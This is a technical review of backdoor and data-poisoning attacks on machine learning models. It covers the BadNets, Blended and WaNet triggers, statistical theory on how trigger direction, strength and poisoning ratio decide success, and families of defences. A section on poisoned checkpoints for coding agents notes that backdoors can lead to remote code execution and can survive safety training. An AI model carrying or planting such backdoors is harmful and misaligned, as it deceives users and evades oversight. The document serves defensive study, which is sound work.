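# Defending against backdoor attacks by using what determines their success

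## What a backdoor attack is and how defenders can respond

A backdoor attack gives a machine learning model a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input the model works about as well as a model without the backdoor, so the people who deploy it have little reason to suspect anything. Attackers often use data poisoning, in which they slip altered examples into the training data so that the model learns the hidden behaviour along with its real task.

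The name comes from ordinary software, where a backdoor is code that lets an intruder in, for example with a password nobody else knows. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, compared the two kinds of backdoor and pointed out that both are hard to find because the system behaves normally until the secret input arrives. Backdoors in neural networks are harder to find in one respect. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read those the way a programmer reads source code.

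The first backdoor attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017 and the first defences a year later. The literature has grown quickly since. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test such defences, covers 183 defence papers, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences.

### How an attack proceeds

The standard example of a backdoor attack involves a stop sign. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs and attacks a network that finds each sign and classifies it as a stop, speed limit or warning sign.

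1. The attacker chooses some of the training photographs that show stop signs.
2. On each one the attacker superimposes the trigger, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign.
3. The attacker changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit". "Speed limit" is the target class, and each altered photograph with its false label is a poisoned example.
4. The poisoned examples go into the training set among the honest ones, and training runs. The learning algorithm tries to fit everything it receives, and a network with enough capacity can fit both lessons: read signs correctly, and answer "speed limit" whenever the yellow square is there.
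5. Months later, perhaps, somebody sticks a yellow note on a real stop sign.

Gu and colleagues tested the attack on a real stop sign near their office. They put a Post-it on the sign and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On the test photographs with the yellow square, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. These neurons were in the network's last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that pick out visual patterns. Several defences depend on traces of the backdoor like these. The backdoor also remained after some retraining. When the researchers adapted the network to Swedish signs by replacing its final layers and keeping the earlier ones, the new network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly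 but only 61.6% of images with the trigger.

### The two measures of success

Researchers measure the result of an attack with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger.

The attacker needs both the attack success rate and clean accuracy to be high. If the attack success rate is low, the backdoor is unreliable, and someone using it to get through a door guarded by face recognition would often fail. If clean accuracy is low, a sensible customer will notice when testing the model on examples held back from training, and will reject it. The yellow-square network would have passed such a test, with an average clean accuracy of 89.3% compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits,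 Gu and colleagues found that the backdoor never raised the error on clean images by more than 0.17 percentage points. The held-back examples contain no triggers, so testing on them cannot reveal how the model responds to a trigger, however many examples the customer uses.

The two goals conflict to some extent. In the digit experiment, a larger poisoning ratio (ρ, the share of training examples that are poisoned) made the backdoor more reliable but the model slightly worse at its intended task. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to keep ρ small, besides the difficulty of getting poisoned examples into someone else's data.

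Researchers judge defences by the same two measures as attacks. A defence should lower the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy, because removing the backdoor is no use if the model no longer works well.

### Three standard triggers

Researchers often use three attacks as test cases: BadNets, Blended and WaNet. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows all three on the same traffic sign. The BadNets version has a small square patch in the lower right corner. The Blended version has a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole sign. The WaNet version looks just like the original.

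Blended comes from Chen and colleagues, and their paper matters as much for its assumptions about the attacker as for its trigger. In BadNets, the attacker is the firm that trains the model for the victim, and it can interfere with anything. Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, such as a dishonest employee on a data collection team, who doesn't know the model, can't see the other training data, and can add only a few examples. Against a face recognition system, about 50 poisoned examples among some 600,000 clean ones, a ρ of less than one in ten thousand, were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. The trigger could also be a physical object, such as an ordinary pair of reading glasses. The system identified different people wearing the glasses as the same target person.

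WaNet's trigger is a slight, smooth warp of the entire image. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, reasoned that people easily spot something that does not belong in a picture but are poor at noticing small geometric distortions, which networks detect easily. Human inspectors misjudged 28.0% of the images in the WaNet test, compared with 7.4% in the patch test and 5.7% in the blending test. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the backdoored network reached a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues because the WaNet attacker controls the training as well as the data.

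All three attacks are usually dirty-label attacks, meaning that they change labels. Someone reviewing the training set can therefore notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit", even if the trigger itself is invisible. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every label correct and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so a reviewer sees a speed-limit sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defence papers test only against changed labels. Over 73% of the defences had been tried on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. The high detection rates in this literature were often measured on small images with visible patches and wrong labels.

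### Poisoned models in the software supply chain

In late 2026, the coding agent, a language model that reads a user's files, edits them and runs commands on the user's machine, is a more pressing case than misread traffic signs, the textbook example for nine years. On 12 November 2026, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an account by Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, warned that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the victim's computer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and developers routinely download checkpoints that strangers have adapted and published.

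In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on that account, planted backdoors in two openly available models and ran them in three coding tools. The attack success rate reached 96.2%, where success meant that the model issued the attacker's command and the tool accepted it. The backdoored models still performed well on ordinary coding tasks, and some scored better than the clean originals on standard benchmarks. A careful user who tests how good a new model is could therefore end up choosing a backdoored one. Syros and colleagues add that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

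In language models, the trigger can be a phrase instead of a patch. In separate work on detecting backdoored models, Microsoft describes the backdoor as a learned instruction to act in a particular way when the phrase appears. Microsoft also cites an earlier finding by the AI company Anthropic that a range of safety training methods failed to remove an existing backdoor.

### What a defender holds, and what that permits

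A defender's options depend first on what they have access to. Someone who gathers the data and trains the model is best placed, and can use two kinds of defence. **Data filtering** means finding and removing poisoned examples from the training set, typically by looking for a group of examples that differs from the rest of its class. **Changed training** leaves some or all of the suspect data in place and alters the learning procedure, or adds modified examples, so that the model doesn't learn to link the trigger to the target class.

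Someone who downloads a finished model has no training set to search, only the model itself and, usually, a small sample of data known to be clean. Defenders can use **model inspection** to check whether the model has a backdoor. One approach tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, a program searches for the smallest change that pushes clean inputs into that class, and a class that needs an unusually small change is a likely target. Defenders can also use **pruning and repair** to try to remove a backdoor, with or without inspecting the model first. They remove neurons that stay idle on clean inputs, because some of these may respond only to the trigger, or continue training the model on the clean sample.

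Some defenders can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as with a model behind a company's web service. Their remaining option is **input detection**, which examines each input as it arrives and holds back those that seem to carry a trigger. A typical test disturbs the input, for instance by mixing it with other images, and checks whether the predicted class changes. An ordinary image soon changes class, while a triggered one tends to stay in the target class as long as the trigger survives. The test has to be fast because it runs while a user waits. Defenders with fuller access can also use input detection, and they can examine the network's internal activity as well as its outputs.

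Abad and colleagues describe access to a small clean sample as a standard assumption in the literature. That assumption is reasonable for traffic signs, which anybody can photograph, but more doubtful for a model trained on text scraped from the internet. If the defender's sample comes from the same source as the poisoned data, it may be poisoned too, and the defender would then be using contaminated data to judge what is normal.

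Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed start from a finished model, and another 33% act during training. They regret the imbalance, because a defence that starts from a finished model starts after the attack has succeeded. That is fair advice for anyone who trains models, but it doesn't help a developer who downloads a checkpoint and has only the finished model to work with.

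### Inputs as points in space

Much of the theory about these defences treats an input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 brightness values, or a single point in a space with 784 dimensions. A training set is a cloud of points, and a trigger moves a point. In the simplest model, which Wang and colleagues analyse, every triggered input moves by the same amount in the same direction, so x becomes x + αv, where v is an arrow of length one in the trigger's direction and α is the trigger's strength. Each training example has probability ρ of receiving both this shift and the target label, and otherwise stays unchanged.

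Whether a given shift is conspicuous depends on the shape of the cloud. If we plot the brightness of one pixel against that of its neighbour, the points form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal, because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. The covariance matrix, usually written Σ, describes this shape in a square table with one row and one column for each coordinate. Its diagonal entries are the variances, which measure how widely each pixel's brightness spreads around its average. The other entries are the covariances, which measure how much the brightness of two pixels rises and falls together. The variance along any direction v is vᵀΣv.

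Suppose each of the two pixels has variance 5 and their covariance is 4. The data then varies most along the diagonal where both pixels brighten together, with variance 5 + 4 = 9. It varies least along the perpendicular diagonal, where one pixel brightens as the other darkens, with variance 5 − 4 = 1. These two directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, meaning they satisfy Σv = λv. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along its eigenvector v, so the eigenvalues here are 9 and 1. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue is therefore a low-variance direction.

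If a point moves 3 units from the middle of the cloud along the long axis, it moves one standard deviation (the square root of 9) and still has plenty of clean neighbours. Along the short axis, the same 3 units are three standard deviations, and if the cloud is roughly bell-shaped, only about 3 clean points in 1,000 lie that far out. The shift along the short axis therefore leaves hardly any clean examples nearby to contradict the attacker's label.

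The handwritten digits are an extreme case. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as one of their triggers, after checking that this corner is always dark in the clean images. Because the pixel never changes in those images, it has zero variance and is a low-variance direction by itself. Brightening it moves every image by the same vector, to a place where there are no clean images. This relation between the trigger and the spread of the clean data is one of three factors that, according to Wang and colleagues, determine how well an attack works. The other two are the trigger's strength and ρ.

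Other triggers are less well described by a constant shift. Blending moves each image part of the way towards the same overlay, so the shift depends partly on the original image. A warp shifts every image differently, so it has no single direction v in pixel space. It may still have one in feature space, the space of vectors that the network computes internally from its inputs, if the network has learned to represent the warp similarly across images. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting x stand for either the raw input or such a feature vector.

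## Three factors that decide whether a backdoor works

A model trained on poisoned data has to fit both the correct labels on clean inputs and the attacker's label on triggered ones. These requirements conflict only where the two kinds of input overlap. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang et al., 2023) bases a theory on this. Its hypothesis is that an effective attack barely changes the model's predictions on the original data, provided those data lie far from the poisoned examples.

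The idea comes from kernel methods, classical algorithms that predict a label by averaging the labels of nearby training examples, giving closer examples more weight. Suppose the trigger moves the poisoned examples far from every clean one. A clean input then has only clean neighbours, so its prediction doesn't change. A triggered input is close to the poisoned examples, which all have the target label, so it gets that label too.

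According to the summary in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), Xian and colleagues proved that, for one kernel method and one bell-shaped distribution, a strong enough trigger can make up for a small ρ as the amount of data grows without limit. The hypothesis can't be used to calculate how effective a particular attack will be. Xian and the same six colleagues worked on that problem later in 2023, in the statistical paper with Wang as first author.

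### The model and the definition of success

Wang and colleagues consider two classes, 1 and 0, with 0 as the target class. The attacker shifts every poisoned example by the same αv and labels it 0, whatever its original label. The attacker chooses ρ, α and v but cannot interfere with training. The learner estimates the probability that each input's label is 1.

The paper scores a model by its risk, the average gap between the model's estimated probability of class 1 and the correct value. For a clean input, the correct value is the true probability of class 1 given that input. For a triggered input, it is 0 because the attacker always wants label 0. Risk differs from the error rate because a model with correct probabilities has zero risk but still misclassifies some inputs where the classes overlap.

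An attack is successful if, as the number of training examples n grows, the poisoned model's risk on clean inputs and its risk on triggered inputs both stay within some fixed multiple of a clean model's risk on clean inputs. Peinemann and colleagues object that the multiple can be very large. If it is 200 and the clean model's risk is 0.002, the risk on triggered inputs could be 0.4, and an unreliable backdoor would count as a success. Because the definition concerns what happens as n grows, it is a weak guide to any one dataset.

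### Upper and lower bounds on the risk

Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on each risk in terms of two quantities. R is the poisoned model's risk on the mixture of clean and triggered inputs from which it learned. This is ordinary learning error, and for many algorithms it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The other quantity, h(r), is the share of clean inputs that lie at least r away from their class mean along v, taken for whichever class has the larger share. If the risk is the average absolute gap, the bounds are:

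- risk on clean inputs ≤ [R + h(α/4)] / (1 − ρ)
- risk on triggered inputs ≤ [R + h(α/4)] / ρ

Other ways of measuring the gap add a constant and an exponent to the h term.

The denominators come from the worst case, in which all the learning error falls on one type of input. Triggered inputs make up a share ρ of the mixture, so if all the error fell on them, their average error would be R/ρ. With R = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, the risk on triggered inputs could be as high as 0.1 from this source alone, while the risk on clean inputs could hardly exceed 0.001. A small ρ can therefore make the backdoor unreliable. When ρ is close to one, the model may instead perform poorly on its real task.

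Wang and colleagues measured both effects on MNIST with a faint two-by-two patch. The attack success rate was 41% at ρ = 0.1%, 92% at 1%, and 98% at 5%. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% even when half the training set was poisoned, then fell to 94% at ρ = 90% and 42% at ρ = 99%. An attacker who cares only about keeping clean accuracy high can therefore choose from a very wide range of ρ.

The h term is a bias, so more data will not reduce it. It comes from regions where clean and triggered inputs mix. If the clean inputs in a region all belong to class 1, and triggered inputs fall there at the same rate as clean ones, then with ρ = 0.05, 95 of every 100 training examples in the region have label 1. A perfect learner estimates the probability of class 1 at 95%, and the trigger fails. If triggered inputs fall there at a thousand times the rate of clean ones, the estimate is less than 2%, and the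 trigger works. A stronger trigger moves inputs to where clean data are rarer, so h falls as α rises.

The bounds are loose because the proof treats a triggered input as possibly confused with clean data unless clean inputs rarely lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length, α, from their mean. Suppose the clean data are bell-shaped, ρ is 0.05 and α is 12 standard deviations. About 0.27% of clean inputs lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the bias adds at most 0.003 to the risk on clean inputs and 0.054 to the risk on triggered ones. If α is 8 standard deviations, the limit for triggered inputs rises to about 0.91, which is almost no guarantee. Theorem 1 also requires α to be at least four times the distance between the two class means along v if the trigger pushes inputs away from the target class and towards the other one.

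Theorem 2 supplies the lower bounds. Let g be the lowest density of clean class-1 inputs in a small ball at distance α from that class's mean, along the trigger's axis. For the absolute gap again:

- risk on clean inputs ≥ C₁ρg − C₂R
- risk on triggered inputs ≥ C₁(1 − ρ)g − C₂R

C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the clean data and the size of the ball. As n grows and R vanishes, the g terms remain. If inputs with the trigger still fall where clean class-1 examples are common, no amount of training data will make the attack succeed.

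### The best direction and the strength it needs

Theorem 3 applies these bounds to clean data in which each class has a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Among triggers of equal strength, the attacker does best with one that points in the direction where the data varies least within each class, which is the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue.

1. A clean model's risk falls as n grows, typically like n^(−c) for some positive c.
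2. The bias h does not fall on its own. For the poisoned model to keep pace with the clean one, h must fall equally fast, so α has to grow with n.
3. If the clean data have variance s² along v, the share of them beyond α/4 shrinks roughly like exp(−α²/(32s²)).
4. Setting this equal to n^(−c) gives α² = 32cs² ln n.

The strength that guarantees success is therefore proportional to s, the standard deviation of the clean data along the trigger, and to √ln n. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, the variances along the two diagonals are 9 and 1, so the attacker needs three times as much strength along the first diagonal as along the second.

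The required trigger strength grows slowly with the number of training examples, n. Ignoring constants, it scales as √ln n, which is about 3.3 for 50,000 examples and 4.6 for a billion. With 20,000 times as much data, an attacker needs a trigger only about 40% stronger, as long as the poisoned fraction ρ stays the same. That assumption is generous to the attacker, since poisoning 1% of a billion examples means poisoning ten million.

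Theorem 3 also shows that a trigger in the best direction fails when α² is below a smaller multiple of ln n. In the proof, the value of α² that guarantees success is more than sixteen times the value that guarantees failure, so the corresponding values of α differ by more than a factor of four. The theorem establishes how fast the required strength grows with n, but not whether a trigger with a strength between those two values succeeds.

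Theorem 4 covers the case in which clean data do not vary along some direction. In that case h is zero at every distance, and a trigger of any strength in that direction succeeds. Gu and colleagues' always-dark corner pixel is such a direction. Wang and colleagues use this result to explain why a trigger can work without people seeing it. High-dimensional data such as images often lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, so they barely vary in many directions, and a shift too small to notice can take an image off the surface. The guarantee depends on n growing without limit and on a learner flexible enough to fit the poisoned data as quickly as the clean data. With a finite sample, a learner that averages over neighbourhoods wider than the shift will not separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

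The paper extends Theorem 4 to generative models, which produce text or images instead of a label. In language, the closest equivalent to a pixel that is always dark is a word that never occurs in ordinary text. In the paper's experiment, a translation model was trained on data that paired a trigger word in the source sentence with a fixed word in the translation. The fixed word appeared in over 96% of translations of triggered sentences, while a standard measure of translation quality fell by only 0.3%.

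### Tests on simulated and real data

In a direct test, Wang and colleagues drew 100 training points from two normal distributions in a plane, centred three units to the left and right of the origin. Each had variance 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. They set ρ to 0.2 and used triggers of strength 1, 3 and 5, each at angles of 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees to the line between the centres. They trained a kernel method on each dataset, tested it on 1,000 inputs, and repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

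Stronger triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs depended heavily on the trigger's angle and was lowest at 90 degrees, the low-variance direction. A trigger of strength 3 moves a point 4.2 standard deviations in that direction, compared with only 1.7 for a horizontal trigger of the same strength. The error on clean inputs varied less with the angle but was larger at small angles.

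The results fit the theory, but 90 degrees is also the one angle perpendicular to the line between the classes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the trigger works so well at that angle because clean data vary little in that direction or because the shift does not interfere with what separates the classes. Theorem 1 also gives no guarantee at 0 or 45 degrees in this setup, since its condition would require strengths of 24 and about 17.

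On real images, the researchers varied the brightness of a square patch in the lower right corner, with ρ = 5% and a ResNet, a common type of image network:

| Patch brightness (0–255) | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST attack success rate | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
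| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Both measures improve as the patch gets brighter, as the bounds predict. The MNIST figures are the better test because the corner of an MNIST image is dark. The patch replaces the pixels underneath it, and replacing a dark pixel is the same as adding to it, so brightness measures α properly. In a CIFAR-10 photograph the corner may be bright, and then a nearly black patch would change it more than a grey one.

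The bias in Theorem 1 cannot account for clean accuracy falling to 82% with the faintest patches. Even if the network could not detect the patch at all, correct labels would outnumber false ones by about 19 to 1 among images of the same kind, so a learner that followed the majority would lose very little accuracy. Some of the drop must therefore come from how the network trained. Theorem 4 also assumes unlimited data. Under that assumption, any brightness should be enough for the attack to work in a corner that clean digits leave dark, but in practice the attack with the faintest patch worked 72% of the time.

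Another experiment compared four attacks on CIFAR-10: BadNets, WaNet and two designed to escape detection. For each dimension of the data, Wang and colleagues divided the shift between clean and triggered inputs by that dimension's standard deviation. WaNet and the two evasive attacks produced larger relative shifts in low-variance dimensions, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their theory. This is modest evidence because dividing by the standard deviation makes any shift look larger where the data vary little, so an attack that moved every dimension equally would show the same pattern. BadNets did not show this pattern clearly, although a bright BadNets patch reached 99% in the table above. A trigger of a given strength is more effective in a low-variance direction, but an attacker who can use a conspicuous trigger does not need such a direction.

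### What separation offers a defender

In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues conclude that the key to a successful attack is separating triggered data from clean data "in a probabilistic sense". They do not derive a defence from this, so the consequences below are inferences from their theorems.

The property that makes a backdoor attack work also makes its poisoned examples easier to detect. A trigger with low bias puts poisoned examples where clean data are rare, so an accurate model of the clean data should mark them as unusual. A detector has to measure distance in standard deviations of the clean data, not in pixels, because a shift along a direction in which clean data never vary can be invisible to a person and still be infinitely many standard deviations long. If the attacker weakens the trigger to hide it, the bias rises and the backdoor becomes less reliable,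 except along directions in which clean data never vary, where the theory sets no minimum strength.

A defender can use this only with a good estimate of how clean data vary, but poisoned examples distort estimates made from the training set by adding variance along v. When ρ is very small, there are also few poisoned outliers to find, and every large dataset contains some unusual clean examples.

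The lower bounds in Theorem 2 depend on the density of class 1, the class the attacker wants inputs to leave. They do not require triggered inputs to be separate from clean examples of the target class. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) report that triggered inputs form a separate cluster in the target class's feature space across many attacks, and that a family of defences depends on this. They then ask whether the separation is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues' theorems do not show that it is, and some attacks deliberately reduce it. A defence that looks for such a cluster may therefore fail against a new attack that does not produce one.

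### How far the assumptions reach

In the theorems, the poisoning ratio ρ stays fixed as the number of training examples n grows. With a single poisoned example, 1/ρ equals n, and Peinemann and colleagues note that the bound on triggered inputs can then become useless. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as the poisoning ratio approaches zero, but conjecture that the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm.

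Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive the exact trade-off between ρ and α for a simpler case with two bell-shaped classes, where ρ is the poisoned share of the class under attack. Poisoning shifts a linear classifier's weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to ρα. The trigger then moves an input a distance α in that direction, so its effect on the classifier's output is proportional to ρα². To keep this effect constant as ρ falls, α must grow like ρ^(−1/2). Seddik and Seddik then add a unit that squares the input's component along one direction, which gives a minimal version of a network that learns its own features. The effect becomes proportional to ρα⁴, so α need only grow like ρ^(−1/4). An attacker who cuts the number of poisoned examples to a hundredth needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about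 three times as strong against the model with the squaring unit.

These exact laws assume that the squaring unit points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained that direction too, it reached 60% to 95% of the best possible overlap with the trigger. They also found that ordinary networks needed weaker triggers when their features were trained than when they were frozen. A defender who estimates the danger from a linear model will therefore tend to underestimate it. Their formula also agrees with Wang and colleagues about direction. The necessary trigger strength is proportional to 1/√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is the standard deviation along v when v is an eigenvector of Σ. A comment in the paper that high-variance directions need weaker triggers contradicts this formula.

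The constant shift is a stronger restriction than it first appears. Wang and colleagues allow x to be a feature vector, which helps with warps and blends. But their theorems take the clean distribution as given, while in practice the network learns its features from the poisoned data, so the clean distribution in feature space depends on the attack. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) analyze the training of a two-layer image network. In their analysis, success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, the trigger's size relative to the useful features, and the number of useful features. The number matters because each useful feature appears in only some of the images, while the trigger appears in every poisoned one. Their network is very simple, but they arrive at similar factors by a different method.

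Wang and colleagues prove their classification results for two classes and for attacks that change the labels. They sketch how the argument would extend to more classes and to clean-label attacks, but do not work out the bounds.

They also assume that clean data become steadily rarer with distance from the class mean, at least far enough out. This is true of bell-shaped distributions but may not be true of a class made up of several groups, such as photographs taken by day and by night, where a longer shift could move an input from one group into another. The claim that a stronger trigger always helps depends on this assumption and on a learner flexible enough to fit both rules. For regularised linear models, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) confirms that the least-variance direction is the most effective but finds that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength.

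## Why a stronger training trigger can make a weaker backdoor

In Wang and colleagues' theorems, a stronger trigger helps the attacker as long as clean data become sparser with distance. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh, Keating and Seroussi, May 2026) finds that beyond a certain strength, a stronger trigger in the training data produces a weaker backdoor. Both results can be true because they rest on different assumptions about what the attacker does after training.

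An attacker uses the trigger twice, first in the poisoned training examples and later on the input meant to activate the backdoor. The trigger is often harder to apply at test time. A sticker on a stop sign has to be small enough that nobody removes it, but the attacker can edit training images as heavily as they like if nobody inspects them. The paper therefore fixes the trigger's strength at test time and varies only its strength in training, α.

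### Two classes and a linear classifier

The clean data form two bell-shaped clusters of equal size, labelled +1 and −1, with centres at μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker takes examples from the −1 class, adds the trigger αv to each and relabels them +1, the target class. The poisoning ratio ρ is the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned.

The model is a linear classifier. It multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 if the total is positive. Two numbers describe almost everything that matters here:

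- w, the learned weight on the trigger, is how much the output rises when an input moves one unit along v.
- m is the average output on clean inputs of class +1. By symmetry, the average on class −1 is −m.

A test trigger of strength α_test raises every output by α_test × w. A triggered input from the −1 class therefore has an average output of α_test × w − m, and the backdoor works more than half the time once α_test × w exceeds m.

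Here the number of dimensions and the number of training examples n grow together, and the dimension ratio κ, the number of dimensions divided by n, stays constant. The individual weights therefore keep some random error however large the problem gets. Classical statistics instead keeps the number of dimensions fixed as n grows, so training eventually determines every weight precisely. A constant ratio is closer to the situation with images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so a training set of 9,600 such photographs has only about three examples per weight.

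The theory also assumes that the trigger is almost perpendicular to the line between the two classes, and that stretching space according to Σ does not change this. This is reasonable for a small patch in a corner, which usually has little to do with what separates the classes, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. However, an attacker could choose a trigger that violates the assumption.

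### The weight on the trigger rises, peaks and falls

The calculation is simplest with squared loss, which for each example is half the squared difference between the model's output and the label, 1 or −1. Training minimises the average loss plus a regularisation term that penalises large weights.

1. A poisoned example starts near −μ and moves by αv, so its average output is αw − m. Its label is +1, so the remaining error is 1 − (αw − m), or 1 + m − αw.
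2. Each poisoned example pushes w upwards in proportion to α times this error. Poisoned examples make up a share ρ of the data, so the total push is ρα(1 + m − αw).
3. Two things resist the push. The data vary along v for reasons unrelated to the label, so any weight there adds noise to the output, and regularisation makes every weight costly. Write g_v for how easily weight can build up along v against this resistance, and τ for a correction that is close to 1 when data are plentiful. At the balance point, w = τg_v × ρα(1 + m − αw).
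4. The unknown w is on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives w = τg_vρ(1 + m)α / (1 + τg_vρα²).

The numerator grows like α and the denominator like α², which is the whole reason for the peak. Since m also changes slightly with α, a second balance equation is necessary, with g_μ in place of g_v for the direction between the classes. Solving the two together gives the paper's formula:

w = Aα / (B + Cα²)

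where A = τρg_v(1 + 2τ(1 − ρ)g_μ), B = 1 + τg_μ and C = τρg_v(1 + τ(1 − ρ)g_μ). The weight is highest at α = √(B/C), where it equals A / (2√(BC)).

If ρ = 0.05, τ = 1 and both g-values are 1, then A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975, so the weight peaks at 0.164 when α is about 4.5. These settings describe plentiful data with variance 1 in every direction, class centres one unit from the midpoint and negligible regularisation. The last two columns give the attack success rate, first for a test trigger of fixed strength 5 and then for one as strong as the training trigger.

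| Training strength α | Error left on poisoned examples | Weight w | Success, test strength 5 | Success, test strength α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.069 | 41% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.121 | 63% | 33% |
| 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.164 | 76% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.123 | 61% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.071 | 39% | 97% |

With a weak training trigger, the poisoned examples look like ordinary members of the −1 class with the wrong label, and the classifier can barely fit them. A very strong trigger makes them easy to fit. At α = 20, a weight of 0.071 already raises their output by 1.41, so fitting them doesn't require a larger weight. When the attacker later uses a trigger of strength 5, the same weight raises the output by only 0.35.

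The last column resolves the apparent conflict with the earlier theorems. Wang and colleagues use the same shift in training and at test time, so their result depends on αw, not on w alone. That product equals Aα² / (B + Cα²), which keeps rising towards a limit as α grows. An attacker who can show the deployed model a trigger as strong as the one in the training data therefore gains from making both stronger.

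When ρ is small and regularisation is negligible, the weight on the trigger peaks at a training strength near s/√ρ, where s is the standard deviation of the clean data along the trigger. If the attacker in the example poisons 1% of the data instead of 5%, the best training strength rises from 4.5 to about 10, and the weight at the peak falls to 0.075. Seddik and Seddik found the same inverse square root of ρ in their linear model. A larger ρ usually raises the weight on the trigger, but lowers it if the training trigger is strong enough. With ρ = 0.05 in this example, that happens only above an α of about 47.

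Most classifiers train with logistic loss, for which no such simple formula exists. Logistic loss becomes almost flat once an example is well on the correct side of the decision boundary, so a strongly triggered example soon has little further effect on training. For this loss, the paper proves that w reaches its maximum at some finite α and then falls at least as fast as (log α)/α, up to a constant.

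### The least-variance direction again

With squared loss, we can also calculate exactly which trigger direction is most damaging. If v is an eigenvector of Σ with variance s², then g_v = 1/(r + τs²), where r is the strength of the regularisation. The weight w increases with g_v at every value of α, so for any given trigger strength, the most damaging trigger points along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by counting how many clean examples lie near the triggered ones. In the linear model, this is because weight along a direction adds less noise to ordinary outputs when the data vary less in that direction.

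In the example, doubling the variance along the trigger halves g_v. The weight then peaks at α = 6.4 instead of 4.5, and the peak drops from 0.164 to 0.116. At α = 1 the extra variance cuts the weight almost in half, from 0.069 to 0.035, but at α = 20 the weight only falls from 0.071 to 0.067. Direction therefore matters most for weak and moderate triggers. This fits the previous section's finding that a bright BadNets patch works well without a clear preference for low-variance directions.

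### Clean accuracy and the noise floor

Clean accuracy rises with the training strength α. At α = 0, the poisoned examples are just mislabelled examples, and they counteract the clean ones. As α grows, the classifier can fit the poisoned examples through w without changing its other weights. In the example, m rises from 0.45 at α = 0 towards 0.487, close to the 0.5 it would reach if the classifier trained on the clean examples alone.

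Accuracy depends on the ratio m/σ, not on m alone, where σ is the standard deviation of the output within a class. If training doubled every weight, m and σ would both double and no prediction would change. The paper splits σ² into three parts. The first comes from the direction that separates the classes and grows along with m². The second comes from the trigger direction and is usually tiny. The third is a noise floor, caused by random errors in thousands of estimated weights, and is proportional to κ. Because the noise floor does not grow with m, raising m makes the noise smaller by comparison.

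With unlimited data, clean accuracy in the example is 84.1% at α = 0, dips to 82.7% at α = 4.5 and returns to 84.1% for very strong triggers. With κ = 0.32, the same formulas give an accuracy of 74.1% at α = 0 and 74.6% at α = 4.5, and it approaches 76.2% for very strong triggers. Accuracy rises partly because the floor shrinks as the errors on poisoned examples shrink. The noise also makes the backdoor less reliable, lowering its success rate at α = 4.5 from 76% to 69% for a test trigger of strength 5.

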